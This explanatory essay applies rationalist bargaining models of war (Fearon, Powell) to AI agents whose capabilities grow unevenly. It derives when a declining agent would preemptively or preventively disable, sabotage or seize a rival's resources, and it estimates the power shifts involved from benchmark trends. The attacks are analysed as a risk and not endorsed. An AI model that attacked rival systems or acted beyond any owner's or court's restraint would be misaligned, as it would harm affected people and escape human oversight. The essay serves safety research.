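# Commitment Problems and Preventive Conflict Among Rapidly Improving AI Agents

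## Why would rational agents fight when a settlement would cost less?

A commitment problem arises when a settlement that all parties prefer to fighting fails because at least one of them would later have reason to break it. Political scientists use the idea to explain wars between states whose leaders understand each other well and would rather not fight. The classic case is a shift in power. A country that will be much stronger in ten years cannot credibly promise not to use that strength against its neighbour, so the neighbour may attack while it still has a decent chance of winning.

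AI safety researchers have taken up the idea because AI agents, software systems that pursue tasks by acting on their own over many steps, may deal with one another while some of them gain strength quickly. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) counts commitment problems among seven factors that could lead groups of such agents to fail. *Conflict*, a chapter in the AI Safety Book textbook, lists shifts in power among the reasons AI agents might fight each other or humans when they could have negotiated.

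Wars keep happening even though everyone knows beforehand that they will be costly. Leaders may be irrational, or they may collect the gains while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, thought both explanations important but set them aside to ask whether two fully rational sides, each bearing its own costs, could still end up fighting. He pointed out that even when each side expects to gain more from a war than it loses, which was a common explanation for fighting, both could do better by settling. If fighting will destroy part of what they are fighting over, they could agree in advance on roughly the division that a fight would produce on average, and share the part that the fight would have destroyed. States sometimes do this. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) gives the example of Carthage, which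 avoided a war with Rome in 238 BC by handing over Sardinia and 1,200 talents. The inefficiency puzzle is why rational parties would ever fight instead of settling.

### The one-round model

Fearon illustrates the point with two people dividing $100. If they agree on a split, each keeps their share. Either can instead start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole $100. A fight is therefore worth $30 to each of them on average (half of $100, less $20), so neither should accept less than $30. Both do better than by fighting under any split that gives each of them between $30 and $70.

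Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem*, an article of 2006, writes the cost of fighting as a fraction of the prize, which makes the general case easy to work out. Call the two agents R and D. R is the rising agent, whose probability of winning a fight will grow, and D is the declining agent, whose probability will fall. In a single round nothing has time to rise or fall, so for the moment the letters are only names. The prize is worth 1. If they fight, R wins all of it with probability p, D wins all of it with probability 1 − p, and the fight destroys a fraction d of its value. On average, then, fighting gives

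- R: p(1 − d)
- D: (1 − p)(1 − d)

R will accept any share of at least p(1 − d). D will accept any division that leaves it at least (1 − p)(1 − d), so R's share can go as high as 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). The divisions between those two limits form the bargaining range, and both sides prefer them to fighting. At each limit, one side is indifferent. The width of the range is d, which is the bargaining surplus, the part of the total left after each side has received what it could secure by fighting.

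Suppose R would win with probability 0.3 and fighting would destroy a fifth of the prize. Fighting is then worth 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 to R and 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 to D. Both would accept any split that gives R between 0.24 and 0.44 of the prize. The surplus from settling is 0.2, the portion that fighting would destroy. If they divide the prize according to their odds, 0.3 to R and 0.7 to D, both do better than by fighting.

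With p at 0.9, R can demand far more, between 0.72 and 0.92, but the range of settlements is as wide as before. A lopsided balance of power therefore does not explain war, and neither does a weak side's resentment of its present share. If p is 0.3 and R holds only 0.1 of the prize today, R would rather fight, since fighting is worth 0.24 to it. But D can prevent the fight by raising R's share to 0.24, which leaves D with 0.76 instead of the 0.56 it could expect from fighting. As Powell notes, D prefers to concede however large the necessary concession is, because R gets the same either way and D keeps what the fight would have destroyed.

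The range of acceptable settlements narrows when fighting would destroy less. If an attack would destroy only 1 percent of the prize, both sides would accept a settlement only if it gave R a share between 0.297 and 0.307. A settlement is still possible, but a small mistake about the odds of winning is enough to make them miss it.

Baliga and Sjöström list the model's usual simplifications: two parties, each acting as a single decision-maker, contest something perfectly divisible, make no errors of perception, and fight at most once, which ends the game. Fearon also assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake. The model is useful because it contains no reason to fight, so anyone explaining war between rational parties has to identify what it leaves out.

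### What could block the settlement

Fearon found three candidates: private information that a party has reason to misrepresent, commitment problems, and prizes that nobody can divide.

Private information can prevent a settlement by making the two sides disagree about the odds. Suppose that R has private knowledge of its own strength and puts its chance of winning at 0.6, while D still puts it at 0.3. With d at 0.2, R insists on at least 0.48, and D will concede no more than 0.44. Given these estimates, no settlement is acceptable to both. R cannot resolve the disagreement just by saying that it is strong, because a weak party would gain by saying the same, and a real demonstration may give away R's advantage. Fearon's example is the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. The Japanese chief of staff, who had much better intelligence,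 thought the chances were about even if Japan attacked at once. The Russians had no reason to believe a Japanese claim that Japan's army was good, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have ruined the plan. An AI agent that had found a flaw in a rival's software would be in a similar position, since the rival could repair the flaw as soon as it saw the proof.

Baliga and Sjöström distinguish private information about a party's costs of fighting from private information about its strength. If both sides know the odds of winning and only the costs are hidden, both will accept a division of the prize according to those odds. If the odds are hidden, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace, even when the parties can sign a binding treaty.

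Powell accepts all this but doubts that it covers enough. If missing information alone explained fighting, fighting should become less likely as the parties learn about each other. In the late 1930s the reverse happened. Britain made concessions while it was unsure how much Hitler wanted. After he occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, it grew more confident about the sort of adversary it faced and less willing to settle. Long civil wars are also hard to explain this way, since after a few years of fighting each side usually has a fair idea of what the other can do. Information still matters, but something else can make rational parties fight even when they have plenty of it.

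Fearon accepted that an indivisible prize could in principle lead rational parties to fight, but he found this explanation unconvincing in practice. Only one prince can sit on a throne, and the quarrel that set off the Franco-Prussian War was over who should have the Spanish one. Fearon argued that parties can usually still settle by paying compensation, taking turns, or drawing lots. He notes that Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

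Powell uses the lottery to remove indivisibility from the list. Suppose R and D agree to a draw that gives R the whole prize with probability 0.3 and D the whole prize with probability 0.7. These are the same odds as in a fight, but a draw destroys nothing, so it is worth 0.3 to R (against 0.24 from fighting) and 0.7 to D (against 0.56), and both prefer it. But if D loses the draw, it has nothing and could still start a fight worth 0.56. Unless something holds D to the result, R has no reason to trust the arrangement. Powell compares this to arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a trial only if the loser cannot go to court anyway. A settlement therefore exists even when the prize is indivisible, but the parties lack a way to bind themselves to it. This seems right, and it leaves information and commitment as the two explanations.

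Fearon argued that anarchy, the absence of anyone to enforce agreements, is not enough to cause war, though many international-relations scholars had treated it as a cause in its own right. In the example above, a division of 0.3 to 0.7 needs no enforcer. R would get only 0.24 by attacking and D only 0.56, so each keeps the bargain out of self-interest. The absence of an enforcer causes problems only when one side has, or will have, a reason to break the deal. Two such situations matter most here.

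One reason is an advantage in striking first. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each prefer peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise, and the prospect of future dealings does not help, because a gunslinger who trusts wrongly is killed. Suppose that R would win with probability 0.45 if it struck first but only 0.15 if it struck second. R will then hold back only for a share of at least 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36. D would win with probability 0.85 if it struck first, so it will hold back only for at least 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. That leaves at most 0.32 for R, so no division satisfies both. An attack made to gain the advantage of striking first is a *preemptive attack*. Fearon suspected that first-strike advantages are rarely large enough to cause a war on their own, and more often make other causes worse by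 narrowing the range of settlements both sides would accept.

The other situation is a coming shift in power. A *preventive attack* is an attack made now to forestall a later loss of relative power, when the other side is not about to attack. D may have nothing to fear from R this year but still fear the bargain it will have to accept once R is stronger. Whether that fear justifies an attack depends on how far and how fast the odds will move, and working that out takes a model with more than one round.

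Both kinds of attack can happen without a misjudgment. In a war of misjudgment, one side is wrong about the odds or the other side's resolve, and better information might have prevented the fighting. But R and D can agree exactly on p today and on what p will be next year, and D may attack because of the change they both expect, so more accurate forecasts would not reassure it.

### The terms applied to AI agents

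AI agents could fight over computing power, energy, money, or permission to use particular data, accounts or machines. Most of these are easy to divide, though sole administrative control of a system is not. By Powell's argument, that difficulty matters only if the agents cannot commit to an arrangement for sharing or compensation. Computing power, like strategic territory, is both something to bargain over and a source of strength, so conceding some now may change the odds of winning a later fight.

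An attack here means one agent disabling another, sabotaging its work or seizing its resources, with or without ordinary weapons. Hammond and colleagues give the example of hacking a system to limit what it can do or the resources it can use. They define conflict much more broadly, to include lawsuits, overfishing and any other case in which agents with partly opposed aims miss an outcome that would have been better for some of them and worse for none. This section uses the narrower sense. Power means only the probability that an agent would win a fight, so an agent with excellent test scores may have very little of it if it can't access its rival's machines. Hammond and colleagues also warn that attacks on AI systems could become less costly if offensive skill grows faster than defence. In the model, this would make d, the cost of fighting, small and the range narrow.

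Some AI agents might have no enforcer above them, even though today's systems have owners who answer to courts. Hammond and colleagues describe the law on AI agents' contracts and on liability for the harm they do as underdeveloped, and see the gap as most serious where agents work with little or no human oversight. People can also deploy agents remotely, and create or delete them easily, which leaves a court or a trading partner with few ways to hold them to account. An agent that buys advertising space for a shoe company still has an enforcer above it. The argument about preventive conflict concerns agents that no court, owner or government could reliably restrain, or agents that expect to reach that position.

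The model also assumes agents with lasting goals and strategic foresight. D must care now about what it will hold later, estimate how the odds will change, and work out what R will then have reason to do. A system with no goals beyond its current task has no motive for a preventive attack, however fast its rivals improve. It is unclear how far present AI systems fit this assumption, or how to settle the question. Hammond and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. On that approach, a group of agents might count as having a goal that none of its members has. The assumption of a single decision-maker is also questionable because software is easy to copy. It may be unclear whether a thousand copies of one system are one party or a thousand, and destroying some of them need not end the contest.

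The argument so far holds even if the agents do not want everything they can get. A *bounded goal* is one that a limited amount of resources can fully satisfy. For example, an agent whose only aim is to preserve one archive needs only a fixed amount of storage and electricity. Such an agent has no use for its rival's share, but it may still have a reason to attack if it cannot count on keeping its own.

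## How does a coming shift in power make an attack rational?

The one-round model covers only today's division of the prize, so D has no future losses to fear. To add the future, suppose the prize yields benefits worth 1 in every round, as a data centre yields computing time every day. R and D agree each round on how to share these benefits. If they fight, the winner keeps the whole prize for good. R's probability of winning is p₁ in the first round, rises to p₂ in the second and stays there. Both agents know this from the start.

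Both agents also care somewhat less about later rounds. The *discount factor*, δ, is the weight, between 0 and 1, that an agent gives to a payoff one round later. If δ is 0.95, a benefit of 1 in the next round is worth 0.95 today, and the same benefit two rounds away is worth about 0.90. A benefit of 1 in every round forever, starting today, is worth 1/(1 − δ), or 20.

R does not want a fight while it is weak, and it can offer D the entire prize in the first round to avoid one. It can also promise D generous shares afterwards, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is stronger. So D has to compare attacking now with one very good round followed by whatever settlement R's later strength will produce. Fearon and Powell both start from this comparison, but they fill in the details differently, and those differences change the answer a good deal.

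### When R makes the demands

In Fearon's model, R makes a demand in every round, and D either accepts it or fights. Fighting causes D a fixed, one-time loss, c. The result is easiest to derive starting from the second round, when R has reached full strength.

From that point on, D could fight and expect (1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c. R knows this and demands as much as D will tolerate, so peace from the second round onwards is worth exactly as much to D as fighting would be. In the first round R can give D at most the whole prize, worth 1. The best that D can hope for by keeping the peace is therefore

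1 + δ[(1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c]

If D attacks in the first round instead, it can expect

(1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c

D attacks if attacking is worth more. Multiplying both expressions by (1 − δ) and cancelling what they have in common turns this into Fearon's condition:

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

The left side is roughly the growth in R's chance of winning, discounted slightly because it comes a round later. The right side depends on D's cost of fighting and is tiny for a patient agent. When δ is 0.95, (1 − δ)² is 0.0025, so even a cost of almost three rounds' worth of the whole prize would deter D from attacking only when the shift is very small.

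D can rationally attack even though war uses up resources and R is willing to give up everything it has in the first round, because R cannot credibly promise to do the same in later rounds. D weighs a one-time gain against a worse position in every later round, and if it cares about the distant future, the gain counts for little.

### When D makes the offers

Powell changes two of these assumptions. In his version, D makes the offers, and fighting permanently destroys a fraction d of the prize, so the winner has less in every later round.

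After the shift, R could expect p₂(1 − d) per round by fighting, so D has to offer it at least that much. D keeps the rest, 1 − p₂(1 − d). The best D can get from peace is the whole prize in the first round and this remainder in every later one:

1 + δ[1 − p₂(1 − d)]/(1 − δ)

An immediate attack is worth (1 − p₁)(1 − d)/(1 − δ), which is larger when

(1 − d)(δp₂ − p₁) > d

Write Δ for the rise in R's chance of winning, p₂ − p₁. For very patient agents, with δ close to 1, the condition becomes

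Δ(1 − d) > d

In each round, the left side is the extra amount R can claim because of its growth, and the right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what R and D together save by not fighting. D attacks when the extra amount is larger than the surplus.

As in the one-round example, suppose R's chance of winning is 0.3 and fighting destroys a fifth of the prize. If δ is 0.95, an immediate attack is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 20 = 11.2 to D. The figures here and below come from putting numbers into Fearon's and Powell's models; neither of them works through this example.

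Suppose R's chance is about to rise by 0.4, to 0.7. From the second round on, R could expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 per round by fighting, which leaves D at most 0.44. Peace is then worth at most 1 + 0.95 × 0.44 × 20 = 9.36 to D, so D attacks. If the rise is only 0.2, R can claim 0.4 per round and D keeps 0.6. Peace is then worth 12.4 to D, so D does not attack. D is indifferent when the rise is about 0.28.

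Even when the rise is 0.4, both agents prefer some settlements to war. If R took a share of 0.3 in every round forever, R would get 6 in total and D would get 14, whereas by fighting at once they could expect only 4.8 and 11.2. But from the second round on, R could get 0.56 per round by fighting, so it has no reason to keep accepting 0.3. D can foresee this, so the settlement fails even though neither agent has been dishonest.

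Powell also states the condition in a form that does not depend on the details of any one model. Let M_R and M_D be the total amounts that R and D could secure for themselves by fighting now, and M_R′ the amount that R could secure by fighting a round later. Peace fails if

δM_R′ − M_R > 1/(1 − δ) − (M_R + M_D)

The right side is again the surplus, now summed over all rounds. In the example, the whole stream is worth 20, and R could secure 4.8 and D 11.2, which leaves a surplus of 4. With a rise of 0.4, the discounted amount that R could secure increases by 5.84, from 4.8 to 10.64. This is more than the surplus, so D attacks. With a rise of 0.2, the increase is only 2.8, and peace holds.

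Powell finds this pattern in research on coups, civil wars and the design of government agencies. In each case the parties cannot commit to future divisions of what is at stake, each can use some kind of power to lock in a share, doing so is wasteful, and the balance of power is changing. The pattern can also appear inside one of the parties. If a ruling faction expects to lose power by accepting a foreign settlement and to keep it by winning a war, it may fight even though its country as a whole would do better to settle. He finds that the same condition applies when a concession, such as strategic territory, itself changes the odds of winning a war. He treats separately the case where deterring an attack year after year uses up more resources than fighting would.

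Under this condition, D can have a reason to attack even if R would not overtake it. If R's chance of winning is about to rise from 0.1 to 0.4, an attack is worth 14.4 to D and peace at most 13.92, so D attacks even though R would probably still lose a war after the shift. D may also have a reason to attack while it is improving quickly, if R is improving faster.

Whether D attacks depends heavily on how much of the prize fighting would destroy. With R starting at 0.3, no amount of growth would lead D to attack if fighting destroyed two fifths of the prize or more. If fighting destroyed only 1 percent, a rise of about 0.03 would be enough. An agent that could disable its rival with little damage to the machines it wanted to take over would be in the second case.

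Patience also makes an attack more attractive. If δ were below 0.55, D would not attack in this example even if R were about to become certain of winning, because D would give too little weight to its future losses. An agent with a short horizon, perhaps because it expects its developer to replace it soon, is safer in this respect.

The shift doesn't have to be certain either, since Powell's more general work allows for shifts that happen by chance. Suppose R may or may not make a breakthrough that would raise its odds by 0.4, and both agents will find out whether it has before they bargain again. Neither agent minds risk for its own sake, so D cares only about the average rise. If the chance of a breakthrough is one in two, the average rise is 0.2 and D waits. If the chance is three in four, the average rise is 0.3 and D attacks, which means it will sometimes fight a war over growth that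 would never have happened.

### Who gets the surplus later

Fearon's and Powell's conditions differ greatly for patient agents. As δ approaches 1, the right side of Fearon's condition approaches zero, so any lasting growth in R's strength is enough to cause an attack. The threshold in Powell's condition instead approaches d/(1 − d), which is 0.25 in the example.

One reason is how they treat costs. A fixed cost, however large, becomes negligible beside an endless stream of benefits if the agents are patient enough. Powell makes this criticism of another of Fearon's models, about bargaining over territory, and it applies here too. If fighting does permanent damage, the cost grows with the benefits and stays important.

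The other reason is who makes the later offers. The agent making an offer can give the other just enough to accept and keep the surplus. After a rise of 0.4, D keeps 0.44 of the prize per round if it makes the later offers, but if R makes them, D gets only what it could get by fighting, 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24.

The table separates the two effects. It shows the smallest rise in R's chance of winning, starting from 0.3, that would lead D to attack. The fixed costs are 2.8 for D and 1.2 for R, which is what each would lose on average at δ = 0.95 if fighting destroyed a fifth of the prize.

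| Cost of fighting | Who makes the later offers | Threshold at δ = 0.95 | Threshold at δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed (as in Fearon) | R (as in Fearon) | 0.023 | 0.003 |
| Fixed | D | 0.223 | 0.043 |
| A fifth of the prize, permanently | R | 0.029 | 0.006 |
| A fifth of the prize, permanently (as in Powell) | D (as in Powell) | 0.279 | 0.256 |

Either of Fearon's assumptions alone makes the threshold shrink toward zero as the agents become more patient. A patient D can tolerate a sizeable shift only under the combination of assumptions that Powell uses.

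It is unclear which version fits AI agents better. A fight that wrecked some servers would be closer to a fixed cost, because the winner could replace them. A fight that destroyed irreplaceable data, or led people to shut part of a network down for good, would be closer to permanent damage. We also have no reason to think that one side would always get the whole surplus. If the agents split it evenly in later rounds, and fighting does permanent damage, the threshold at δ = 0.95 is a rise of about 0.15.

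R can always fight, so it will never accept less than it could secure by fighting, whatever the bargaining procedure. If the rise exceeds Powell's threshold of 0.28, no procedure can keep the peace unless R can bind itself. If the rise is between 0.03 and 0.28, the outcome depends on how well D expects to do in negotiations with a stronger R.

Even a very strong R might not get everything. In the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) points out that a party certain to lose can still impose the costs of fighting on the other side, and may get a small concession in return for sparing it. If R were certain to win after the shift, D could still keep 0.2 of the prize if D made the offers, but would keep nothing if R made them.

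### The peace that D fears

Fearon stresses that the declining side, D, attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept after the shift, not because it expects R to attack later. In both models the agents would go on settling peacefully after the shift, because fighting would still be wasteful and R could get what it wanted by asking. Fearon's example is the war over Kuwait. He argues that even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States next. But it would have controlled enough oil to have considerable leverage over an oil-dependent economy, and the war was meant to prevent that.

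This makes it hard for R to reassure D. Even if R proved that it would never attack D, perhaps by giving up a weapon useful only for a surprise attack, D would still have a reason to fight if R kept the ability to win a war that D started or to make D worse off for refusing its terms. D needs a guarantee about the terms of later settlements.

An attack can also be rational when the agents have no doubts about each other's motives. In Fearon's model, each side knows exactly what the other wants, and knows that the other would prefer to avoid the costs of war. Many accounts of arms races rely instead on suspicion, with each side arming because it cannot tell whether the other is aggressive or only frightened. R's incentive to ask for more comes from its new position, so a milder R with the same interests and the same odds of winning would also ask for more.

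An accurate forecast can lead to an attack that a mistaken one would have prevented. Suppose the true rise is 0.4 but D expects 0.2. D thinks peace is worth 12.4, so it settles, and finds out in the second round that it made a bad bargain. By then its chance of winning a fight has fallen to 0.3, and it has no reason to start one. Fearon accordingly writes that preventive war happens partly *because* the two sides agree about their relative power.

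D also has a commitment problem in the model. Fearon observes that if D could commit to fighting in the second round rather than accepting R's increased demands, its bargaining position would not weaken and it would not need to attack in the first round. D cannot make this commitment because in the second round it will prefer a poor settlement to a war it will probably lose, and R, knowing this, will demand more.

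In the example, this repair works only for moderate shifts. Suppose R makes the demands and its chance of winning rises by 0.2. Without any commitment, D can expect 0.4 of the prize per round after the shift, so peace is worth 8.6 to D and it attacks. If D could commit to fighting unless it received 0.6, R would give in, since it could get no more than 0.4 by fighting. Peace would then be worth 12.4 to D, and it would have no reason to attack. But if R's chance of winning rises by 0.4, R could get 0.56 by fighting, so it would rather fight than leave D more than 0.44. At 0.44 per round, peace is worth only 9.36 to D, and it still prefers to attack at once. Shifts between the two thresholds therefore lead to war because D cannot commit to standing firm. Beyond the higher threshold, even that commitment would not prevent the attack, and only a limit on what R can later claim or on R's growth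 would.

### Gradual growth

Assuming a sudden jump in power from one round to the next makes the conditions easier to derive, but power usually shifts more slowly. Gradual growth can still lead D to attack, even if no single step is large enough to do so on its own, because D can look more than one round ahead.

Let p(t) be R's chance of winning in round t, and suppose that D considers keeping the peace for k rounds. The best it could possibly do is to have the whole prize in each of those rounds. After that, R can secure p(t + k)(1 − d) in every round by fighting, so D can have no more than what remains. D's total from peace cannot exceed

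[1 − δᵏp(t + k)(1 − d)]/(1 − δ)

Comparing this with the value of an immediate attack, as before, shows that no lasting peace is possible if, for some number of rounds k,

(1 − d)[δᵏp(t + k) − p(t)] > d

When k equals 1, this is Powell's condition for a single step. The extension only sums what D could lose over a longer period.

If the rise from 0.3 to 0.7 takes four rounds, at 0.1 per round, no single step comes close to the threshold for an attack. Over all four rounds, though, the left side is 0.8 × (0.95⁴ × 0.7 − 0.3) = 0.216, which is more than 0.2. D gets 11.2 from attacking and at most 10.88 from peace, so it attacks. If the same rise takes five rounds, the left side is 0.193, and if it takes eight, it is 0.132. In both cases D keeps the peace, provided it gets the surplus in later bargaining. If R gets the surplus, D attacks even when the rise takes eight rounds.

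Slow growth is safer because R has more time to make concessions. While R is still weak, it can give D the entire prize every round, and it starts to take a share later. With an eight-round rise, these concessions can make peace worth up to 12.57 to D, well above the value of fighting.

The speed of R's growth therefore matters because D discounts the future. In this example, D attacks if it gives payoffs on the date R stops growing more than about 79 percent of the weight it gives to payoffs today. At δ = 0.95, a steady rise causes an attack only if it is complete within four rounds. At δ = 0.99 the rise can take up to 23 rounds, and at δ = 0.999 up to 241. A very patient agent thus responds almost entirely to the total size of the shift. If D were such an agent, slowing R's growth would do little to reduce its incentive to attack unless R also ended up weaker.

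Krainin (2015) reached a similar conclusion about states. He derived a sufficient condition for preventive war, which implies that relatively slow but persistent shifts in power can cause a war, and that they may do so only after some delay. He presented this as a link between the bargaining models and power transition theory, an older body of research that emphasises long-term changes in the strength of states. The four-round example uses Powell's assumptions and is not taken from Krainin, but it shows how small steps can add up in this way.

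A simple example also reproduces the delay. Suppose both agents expect R's chance of winning to stay at 0.3 for ten rounds and then jump to 0.7. D has no reason to attack at the beginning. It can settle for 0.76 of the prize in each of the first nine rounds, since R will accept 0.24, and attack in the tenth, when its odds are still as good as in the first. The condition above rules out a peace that lasts through the shift, but it doesn't require war to begin at once, so nine peaceful rounds would be poor evidence that the agents had found a stable arrangement.

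Steady growth changes the timing, because D's odds worsen every round it waits. R's *window of vulnerability* is the period in which it can still be defeated with acceptable losses. In the four-round example, it lasts one round. If D lets that round pass, R's chance of winning is already 0.4, an attack is worth only 9.6, and peace is worth up to 10.4. D would regret having waited but would no longer have a reason to fight. An agent in this situation has to decide before its rival has done anything alarming.

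### Striking first

So far it has made no difference who attacks. If the attacker has better odds, waiting is dangerous for another reason. Powell supposes that R wins with probability p + f if it strikes first and p − f if D does, so that 2f measures the advantage of striking first. R will hold back only for a share of at least (p + f)(1 − d), and D only for at least (1 − p + f)(1 − d). Together these come to more than the whole prize when

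2f(1 − d) > d

This has the same form as his condition for a shift in power, with 2f in place of Δ, and he argues that the resemblance is real. When D decides to negotiate, it gives up its chance to strike first and hands that chance to R. R's probability of winning rises from p − f to p + f between D's decision and R's, although neither side has grown stronger. In the earlier example, R would win with probability 0.45 by striking first and 0.15 by striking second, so each round of talks amounts to a shift of 0.3. With a fifth of the prize at stake, that is enough to make peace impossible for patient agents.

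The first-strike argument applies only when striking first improves the odds of winning. Fearon distinguishes this from two other meanings of offensive advantage. If attacking merely takes fewer resources than defending, the range of settlements narrows but no commitment problem arises. If new weapons make total victory and total defeat more likely, and stalemate less likely, war becomes riskier for both sides, which may give them more reason to settle. A new hacking technique could have any of these effects. It creates a first-strike advantage if it works only against an unsuspecting target, but not if it just reduces the resources everybody needs to attack, whoever moves first.

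First-strike advantages and growth add together. Suppose R starts at 0.3 and f is 0.1, so the advantage of striking first is 0.2. Neither this advantage nor a coming rise of 0.15 would cause a war by itself, but together they do. Attacking now gives D a 0.8 chance of winning and is worth 12.8. If D waits, R will soon be able to strike first with a 0.55 chance of winning, and peace is worth at most 11.64 to D, so D attacks. This fits Fearon's view that first-strike advantages mainly make other causes of war worse.

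They also give R a reason to attack. R would normally have the least reason to want a war, since its position improves every round. But suppose that its chance of winning is about to rise from 0.3 to 0.7 and that f is only 0.05. D then prefers to attack now, and R can work this out. If R waits for D to attack, it wins with probability 0.25 and can expect 4. If R attacks first, it wins with probability 0.35 and can expect 5.6. Peace would have brought R at least 11.4, but D's incentive to attack rules it out. R's attack would be preemptive, because it responds to the preventive attack that R expects from D. In an actual conflict, the rising agent might well attack first even though the declining agent's fear was the underlying cause.

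When power is shifting, D would gain by attacking whatever R intends. This differs from the problem of mutual fear. Thomas Schelling, the economist and nuclear strategist, suggested that two sides who both wanted peace might still go to war, each fearing that the other's fear would make it attack. Fearon doubts that this would happen between two rational parties who would each hold back if they expected the other to, because they could simply tell each other so. He also cites earlier work by Powell arguing that no such spiral exists between rational adversaries. Talking is less useful when power is shifting, because R has no reason to believe D's promise not to attack, which D would be better off breaking.

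## Is AI capability growing unevenly enough to shift power that far?

An AI agent's growth gives a rival a reason to attack only if it changes who would win a fight. Absolute growth is how much an agent improves, and relative growth is how much more it improves than its rival. The power shift is the resulting change in p. Of the three, only the power shift enters Fearon's and Powell's conditions. Published measurements mostly track absolute growth. Some allow a comparison between rivals, but they do not measure p.

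To get from growth to p, suppose that the odds of winning equal the ratio of the two agents' strengths:

p/(1 − p) = R's strength / D's strength

Treating p as R's share of the two agents' combined strength is an assumption that keeps the arithmetic simple, not a finding about AI agents. For p to rise from 0.3 to 0.7, R must go from three sevenths of D's strength to seven thirds, so the ratio of R's strength to D's has to grow about 5.4-fold. If R doubles its strength every 4 months and D every 8, the ratio doubles every 8 months and p reaches 0.7 in about 20 months. If D doubles every 5 months instead, the same shift takes about 49 months. If both double every 4 months, each is 32 times as strong after 20 months, but p is still 0.3 and D has no more reason to attack than it did at the start.

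Whether the 20-month shift gives D a reason to attack depends on how much D cares about the future. If a fight destroys a fifth of the prize, the many-round condition requires 0.8 times the discounted rise in p to exceed 0.2. If D discounts the future by 5 percent a year, the left side is about 0.27, so D attacks. At that rate, the 49-month shift barely meets the condition, at 0.21. If D discounts by 5 percent a month, R's 0.7 probability of winning in 20 months counts for only 0.25 today, and the condition fails. For the 20-month shift, D attacks only if it discounts by less than about 14 percent a year. An agent might discount by as much as 5 percent a month if there were a one-in-twenty chance each month that its developer would retire it, and it cared about nothing after that.

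The result also depends on the formula for the odds. p would reach 0.7 in about 10 months if the odds rose with the square of the ratio, and in about 39 months if they rose with its square root. If a well-defended system were almost impossible to break into, even a large advantage in strength might not change p.

### What a lead on tests is worth

The philosopher Simon Goldstein points out in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that there is no obvious way to convert the percentage of test questions an AI answers correctly into its chance of victory.

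The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests of AI systems into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In late April 2026, OpenAI's best model scored 161.7 and Anthropic's scored 155.9. The index has no natural unit, so these scores alone don't determine how likely an agent running on OpenAI's model would be to win a conflict with one running on Anthropic's. If strength equalled the score, the probability would be 0.51. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) defines capability so that each extra point multiplies it by about 2.7. If strength grew that way, the probability would be 0.997.

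A less arbitrary conversion expresses index points as equivalent computing power. Cunningham and colleagues treat the amount of research that AI systems can do as depending on how many copies run and how good each copy is. Earlier estimates of the trade-off between the two imply that one extra index point is worth 16 to 35 percent more computing power. By these estimates, OpenAI's 5.8-point lead was equivalent to having 2.4 to 5.7 times as much computing power. If strength in a fight worked the same way, and both agents had equal computing power, the one on the better model would win with probability 0.70 to 0.85.

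This conversion is still a rough guide. Cunningham and colleagues call the underlying estimate out of date, and it combines two studies that used different tasks. It also concerns research rather than fighting. But the conversion shows that computing power can make up for a worse model, which a comparison of test scores alone leaves out.

### Speed and unevenness so far

The highest score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On the conversion above, this means that strength doubles every two to four months. A longer series from Epoch AI, with different starting dates, shows growth of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards.

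METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. Epoch AI found that growth on this measure sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. In May 2026, however, METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks. Two very strong models could therefore get similar results even if one was well ahead. A model with twice its rival's horizon is also not necessarily twice as strong in a fight.

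These figures describe absolute growth. For relative growth, Epoch AI's scores allow a comparison between the best available models of two developers:

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 150.0 | 144.4 | 5.6 |
| Late November 2025 | 150.3 | 150.0 | 0.3 |
| Mid-December 2025 | 155.1 | 150.0 | 5.1 |
| Early February 2026 | 156.2 | 155.0 | 1.2 |
| Late April 2026 | 161.7 | 155.9 | 5.8 |
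| June 2026 | 161.7 | 162.5 | −0.8 |

Both developers gained more than 11 points in ten months, but the gap between them never exceeded 6 points and repeatedly almost closed. On the rough conversion above, moving from equal scores to a 5.8-point lead would raise p by 0.20 to 0.35. Powell's threshold of 0.25 for very patient agents falls within that range, so the past year's gaps might have been large enough to reach it if they had been permanent, the agents had equal computing power, and their ability to fight matched their ability to do research.

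The smaller leads may not be real. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5, the Anthropic model that took first place in June, a 90 percent interval of 159.3 to 165.8. In another Epoch AI table, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead of it by 0.3 points. Epoch AI also notes that scores can shift when new results come in and that developers can tune their models for particular tests.

AI models now hold the lead only briefly. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top position changed hands 17 times after February 2024, and that the median model held it for about seven weeks. Before that, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year. The longest lead since, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. But these figures are for models, and a developer often overtakes its own model. Among the reasoning models that set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026, the leading model changed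 12 times but the leading developer only 5 times. OpenAI held the lead for three stretches of six to seven months each, and Google interrupted it twice, once for about two weeks and once for about three.

### Would AI research on AI widen the gaps?

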